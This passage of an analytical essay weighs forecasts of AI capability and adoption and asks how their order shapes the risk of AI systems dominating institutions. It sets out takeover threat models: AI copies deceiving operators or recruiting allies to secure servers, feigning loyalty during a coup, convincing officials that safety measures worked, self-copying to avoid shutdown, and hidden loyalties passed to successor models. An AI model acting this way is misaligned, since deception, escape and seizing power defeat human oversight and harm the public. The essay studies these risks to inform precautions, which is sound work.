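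The evidence on text-based work looks more like the first forecast. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on over 6,000 tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. AI improved across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in any one kind. If the trend continues, its success rate on most text-based tasks will be 88% to 97% by 2030. But "success" here means work of minimally sufficient quality, and the study covers only tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so it is weak evidence about whole jobs.

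| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Machines could do every task; every occupation | 2047; 2116 | Science continues undisrupted |
| December 2024 survey, in Portfolio | The same two milestones | 2042; 2098 | Feasibility, not use |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in mainly non-physical occupations | 2050 (experts); 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
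| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Includes robotics |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | No deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
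| Erdil, in Erdil and Barnett, early 2025 | AI could do any remote job | About 2055 | Feasibility, not use |
| Erdil and Barnett, early 2025 | Growth above 5% for a couple of years | About 2060 (Erdil); 2035–2040 (Barnett) | None given |

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months took six to 18. Todd's own projections from March 2025 were also too low.

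In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, based on preliminary data. By November their group thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The assessments measure different things, but the quick change from behind schedule to ahead of it shows that even specialists' forecasts are unsettled.

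Whether a forecast was too slow can also depend on the measure. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's three groups expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to rise from an hour and a half to between three and three and a half hours by the end of the year. By November, estimates based on benchmark scores had reached six hours or more, but Naam still found horizons of under 20 minutes on real assignments. The groups' forecasts were too low for benchmarks, but would have been far too high as predictions about everyday work.

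The revenue evidence doesn't show that forecasters expected adoption too early and capability too late. If they had, capability would be more likely to come first than the published dates suggest. In 2023 Erdil thought leading AI companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in about a decade. In 2025 he conceded that he had been too pessimistic about both revenue and mathematics, and he considered revenue the more informative mistake. By September 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue had reportedly reached about $70 billion.

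Productivity forecasts have hardly been tested, since the economists' first target year is 2030. So far, most executives report no effect on sales per employee, which fits the economists' modest expectations better than predictions of an imminent boom. The target date for executives' own forecast of slight job cuts hasn't arrived either.

This record is too short to justify moving every capability date earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge how well calibrated forecasters are, and that people with similar training who see the same data often reach very different conclusions. Todd's 18 months also cover a single period of rapid progress, so the fact that hundreds of forecasters all underestimated it is much weaker evidence than hundreds of independent errors would be.

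## What does the order change about the danger of AI dominance?

AI systems would dominate if they, rather than people, decided what governments, armies and large companies did, and people couldn't change that. This could happen in two main ways. AI of roughly human ability might gain leverage from already running work that people depended on, and would then need only a small advantage. Or a strongly superhuman system with hardly any role in the economy might outwit everybody who tried to stop it. Either way, AI would have to be pursuing goals that people didn't intend, or helping a few people against everyone else.

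A simple calculation shows how position can make up for ability. It builds on a comment on *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, an online essay about what stops ambitious people from taking over the world and whether the same things would stop an AI. The commenter imagines a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping the AI. If the obstacles are independent, the chance of getting past them all is

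P = (1 − q)^n

where n is the number of obstacles and q is the chance that each one stops the AI. With the commenter's numbers, P is about 1 in 23,000. If the AI were more capable, so that each obstacle had only a 0.5% chance of stopping it, P would rise to about 1 in 150. But P would rise just as much if the AI were no more capable and its existing job had already taken it past half the obstacles. An AI that runs a bank's payment system, for example, doesn't have to break into it. The numbers are invented, and real obstacles aren't independent, since one failed attempt would put people on guard against the next.

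### Power from position

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could defeat humanity without being any more intelligent than people. He assumed for the sake of argument that human-level systems would work together to overthrow us, and asked whether they could succeed. He thought they could, mainly because there would be so many of them. In his example, training the first human-level system takes 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run the system for

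10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to pay for more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of multiplying AI systems and putting them in charge of things, because doing so will be profitable. To be safe from shutdown, the systems would still need servers that people couldn't easily switch off. They might get these by recruiting human allies, or by deceiving the company that runs them about what its servers are doing. If they already operated large numbers of military drones, they might be able to defend a server site openly.

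Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend entirely on integration. If people used very little AI, a single system that broke into enough servers could copy itself and find plenty of spare chips, with few other AIs competing for them. He thinks this would in many ways be more dangerous than a world full of AI workers.

Matthew Barnett expects AI to take over ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research. He thinks an AI coup is possible but doubts that AI would need to seize power, because he expects people to hand over control voluntarily. He is less worried about particular dangerous abilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, than about AI becoming useful enough for people to adopt it everywhere. In his view, the important thing is to hand over control responsibly.

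*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how such a handover could go badly even if no AI tried to gain power. People influence society deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence it without trying, because companies and governments need their labour. A state funded by taxes on wages has good reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it were funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, it would have much less reason to care what they thought.

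Losing influence in one area could also make it harder to keep in another. A company that profits from replacing employees can spend some of that money lobbying for rules that let it replace more. Managers who resist replacing employees may lose business to competitors who don't. People might still get richer for a while, even as AI made more and more of the economy's decisions. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities even though the economic statistics looked good.

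This would probably take much deeper integration than AI doing half of cognitive work. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at around 60%. On Dingel and Neiman's figures, AI at the 50% line would replace about 23% of wages. Even if nobody it displaced found other work and output stayed the same, labour's share would be

0.6 × (1 − 0.23) ≈ 46%

Businesses and governments would still depend heavily on what people earned and spent. But the trend would be hard to reverse, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. They argue that making each AI system do what its developers intend wouldn't be enough, because a system could faithfully serve a company whose interests no longer matched the public's.

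### Power from ability

A strongly superhuman system might not need a job to become dominant. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return could easily come before AI noticeably affects economic growth. He expects people to lose their influence over the future gradually.

Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from what AI can do, each after some delay. Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect the same abilities to cause both, or the delays to be equally long. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than people in a great many jobs, and firms have to design products and build factories. But a single very capable system might be able to become the power behind a political faction, even if it cost $1 million a day to run, or $365 million a year. That is about 0.3% of the reported combined revenue of OpenAI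 and Anthropic.

The system wouldn't have to conquer a country either, because it could wait once nobody was likely to restrain it. If the method meant to make it safe had failed, it would only have to help convince officials that the method had worked and that people asking for more safeguards were paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already.

Kokotajlo lists several other possibilities, some of which don't require AI to have goals of its own. A company or government that dismissed the risks could use its latest AI to win the argument about them. AI propaganda could damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer agree on what to do. Rival powers might keep their best AI for themselves, so that it had little visible effect on the economy. Having so many possibilities makes it more likely that at least one will happen before growth speeds up, but he doesn't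 estimate how likely each one is. He also accepts that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates. Christiano, whose growth test he was criticising, still expected growth to come first.

Kokotajlo's main historical example is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. He thinks it was already too late for other peoples to do much about it. Yet the Industrial Revolution is usually said to have started in 1760, and world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850.

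The example is weaker than it first appears, because growth may not have been normal in 1700. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* noted that Britain's population grew about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even 0.14% was fast by historical standards. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and 1000 AD, whereas standard estimates are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo replied that the world figures he was using still looked fairly ordinary until about 1700, but accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

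The conquests are also an imperfect comparison. In an earlier essay, *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo argued that small forces with somewhat better technology and strategy quickly took over large regions. But smallpox had killed many of the people Cortés and Pizarro were fighting, and most of the soldiers on Cortés's side were local allies. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had no help from disease in the Indian Ocean, but he mostly captured ports, not whole countries. None of these men was more intelligent than his opponents, so their success is weak evidence of what a strongly superhuman system could do. If anything, Cortés's alliances suggest that a newcomer can achieve a lot with a modest advantage by taking sides in existing conflicts.

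### Why a few positions could matter more than most jobs

The share of wages is a poor measure of how close AI is to dominance, because AI could do most office work without controlling any weapons, or control weapons while doing hardly any office work. No other institution can overrule the rest as easily as the armed forces, which usually employ a small percentage of a country's workers.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a few people might use AI to seize a state, assuming that AI has overtaken the best human experts in fields such as military strategy and cyberattack. Past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Until now, a coup has needed soldiers willing to take part and officials willing to run the country afterwards. Robots trained to obey the head of state might not refuse an illegal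 order, and a strike by civil servants would achieve less if AI could do their jobs.

Forethought notes that if the AI only appeared loyal to the plotters, the coup might succeed at first and the AI might then take power from them. An AI acting entirely for its own purposes would also need to control only part of a country's forces, if it could keep the rest from intervening.

In AI companies, too, authority could matter far more than the number of jobs. AI research accounts for perhaps 0.02% of the world's wages, but AI systems that do this research help build all the others. Forethought describes how a chief executive could order an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive. Those models could do the same to their successors, some of which might eventually control military robots. Researchers have already built experimental models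 that hide their aims until they can act on them. But nobody has shown that a hidden loyalty could survive several generations of models and the tests that armies would run.

### What governments had handed over by late 2026

The US armed forces were preparing to give AI much more authority, but officials said people still made every decision to strike. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The directive doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate, so it doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

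The Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026 but didn't announce the change. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new version anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Currently, a person initiates the action. The doctrine also raises the possibility that the speed of war will require fully autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal problems and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

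President Trump then ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive and required AI to be reliable and controllable. The memorandum counts a system as controllable if people can monitor it and correct it when necessary, which is less demanding than having them approve its actions in advance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service.

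One provision of the order could make mistakes harder to reverse. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that withdraws its product during a war. But a developer that discovered one of its models had been concealing its aims would have to persuade the government to stop using the model.

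The provision came after a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. According to AP, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the AI in any way it considered lawful. Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Anthropic sued. The government evidently believed it could manage without one company's AI. That is much easier than managing without AI altogether, because other companies sell similar models.

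By autumn the Pentagon was also planning a separate headquarters for drones and robots. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command should be ready for its first operations by 1 October 2027. It would put scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Creating it requires legislation, but the project's leaders wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't act. A single command might make it easier to set and enforce rules for autonomous weapons, but it would also put more of those weapons under one person, which increases the risk that Forethought describes.

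The Pentagon was more cautious about software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* covers an instruction that took effect on 8 September. Developers must treat code written by AI as unverified. A person must review and approve any change AI makes to functions critical to safety or security. Developers must also record which models they used, so that the department can find the code a model wrote if that model later proves faulty.

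Outside the armed forces, AI mostly had narrower authority. Most of the risk-scoring tools in Narayanan and Kapoor's collection still used decades-old statistics. Federal agencies used Claude, but that doesn't mean they let it decide anything. In infrastructure, Google was using DeepMind's AI by 2016 to manage its servers' energy use, and cut the energy needed to cool them by 40%. Algorithms also make many decisions in trading and logistics. These systems can do damage if they fail, but a system that controls cooling fans has no authority over anything else.

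### Would slow integration keep people in control?

People who expect slow integration have good reason to think it would be safer, because society could learn what to fix from small failures while AI still had little authority. If an AI wrongly refused claims at one insurer, regulators could act before most other insurers used it. OpenAI supported this view when it responded to the July 2026 break-out by quickly stopping its riskiest work and strengthening its monitoring.

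Karnofsky also expects warning signs, but he compares AI systems with people who want to overthrow a government. Such people mostly wait to attack until they see a chance of winning together. If AI behaved like this, most visible failures would be accidents, and fixing them would make AI seem more trustworthy than it was. But people might also unite quickly once they recognised an attempted takeover, since nearly everyone would lose from it.

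Dependence also makes it harder to act on a warning. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns to stop AI before it becomes too powerful to control, gives an example in its essay *Takeover Not Required*. A hospital saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it. Once doctors are used to the higher number, removing the AI looks like killing 100 patients a week. The essay also cites Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes in his honour. After an outcry, it instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

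Turning off every AI at once would be at least as hard if people disagreed about whether there was any danger. But people rarely have to choose between keeping every AI system and switching them all off. A hospital, for example, can withdraw one faulty model and keep the rest. We can't judge from OpenAI's pauses how well a larger withdrawal would work, because customers could keep using its existing models.

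Another reason for optimism is that in an economy full of AI, many systems would work for rival firms. One insurer's AI has no obvious reason to help another's. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* makes a similar point about ambitious people, whose rivals seize many of the same opportunities and join forces against anyone who gets too far ahead. Even a small difference in goals might stop powerful AIs from cooperating.

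Karnofsky thinks there is at least a reasonable chance that AIs would cooperate with one another, because developers will probably build them in very similar ways. Kokotajlo adds that European empires conquered much of the world while fighting one another. Rivalry between AIs might therefore not protect people. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require AIs to cooperate.

The number of different models probably matters more than the number of firms using them. If 500 insurers all use the same model, a hidden flaw could affect all 500 at once. If they are split evenly among five models from developers with different methods, a flaw in one model might affect only about 100. But if those developers all train their models on text written by the same earlier system, the five models may still share flaws.

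Doing a job isn't the same as controlling an institution. An insurer can't operate without its claims handlers, but they don't control it, because the directors can dismiss them and the courts will back the directors. Human power depends heavily on other people accepting it, and there is no reason to assume they would accept an AI's.

Claims handlers, however, would have to organise before they could stop work together. Copies of one model might all stop for the same reason without organising, and the directors would have no trained staff to replace them. Managers may also stop exercising their authority. In an example from MIRI, two investment firms use equally good AIs to choose trades. One has a team that checks every recommendation, while the other follows them without checking. If the AIs reliably outperform human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a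 day and will earn much more.

This pressure is strongest in businesses like trading, where acting faster makes more money and results are quick to measure. An insurer gains much less from settling a claim in a second instead of a day. Even where managers stop checking, an AI with an ordinary job would be better able to obstruct people than to command them. It could stop a company's payroll, but it couldn't make soldiers follow its orders. To govern, it would also need a position in an institution that others already obey, or help from the people who run one.

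### How the precautions differ

| | If integration comes first | If capability comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Probably years, with many visible failures | Possibly months, with most of the evidence inside one company |
| Ability needed for dominance | Roughly human, if AI holds the right positions | Far beyond human, unless people quickly give it authority |
| Reversibility | Possible for a long time, but more and more expensive | Cheap at first, but possibly only for a short time |
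| Useful precautions | Trained staff, limits on authority, several suppliers | Secure data centres, outside evaluators, limits on internal use |

People could lose the ability to take work back before AI has taken it over. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and individuals have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace. Suppose an insurer stops training claims handlers and 15% of them leave each year. After five years, 44% remain (0.85^5), whether or not the AI is good enough to replace them. The most useful precaution is to keep some people in practice, for instance by having them settle a random sample of claims without AI and running the whole department by hand for a day each year. This costs money every year and seems wasteful until something goes wrong, so competing firms may not do it unless a regulator requires it.

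If AI becomes strongly superhuman before it takes over most work, switching off a dangerous system would hardly affect the public, because few people would be using it. Its developer might still be reluctant, since the system would be its most valuable product and could be months ahead of its rivals' models. Switching it off might also become impossible as soon as the system copied itself to other servers or won over the people in charge of it. Precautions would therefore have to be in place before training finished. Those precautions include outside evaluators with full access and monitoring that the system can't tamper with, but drills at insurers would make little difference.

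Some precautions against one danger make another worse. Keeping a very capable model from the public reduces misuse, but it means only a few executives or officials can use the model, which Forethought considers one of the main risk factors for a coup. Forethought recommends sharing such capabilities with several independent organisations. Keeping AI out of government limits the authority AI has, but it could leave officials with little experience of AI when a much stronger system arrives.

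A few measures make sense whichever comes first. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one provider, and that nobody be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. The White House also wants several suppliers, mainly to get the best models and avoid depending on one company. Having several suppliers would give some protection against a coup, as long as no one person controlled all their systems. Developers can also check their models for hidden loyalties before releasing them.

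The two dangers could also combine. Firms and governments might give authority to AI of roughly human ability, learn to trust it over several years, and then replace it with a strongly superhuman model that inherited the same access. MIRI notes that most users switch to a better model as soon as they can. Trump's memorandum gave agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. In the calculation with a thousand obstacles, an AI that had half as many left and was half as likely to fail at each would have about an 8% chance of getting past them all, compared with less than 1% for an AI with only one of those advantages. Organisations could reduce this risk by giving each new model little authority at first, as they would a new employee, however well its predecessor had behaved.
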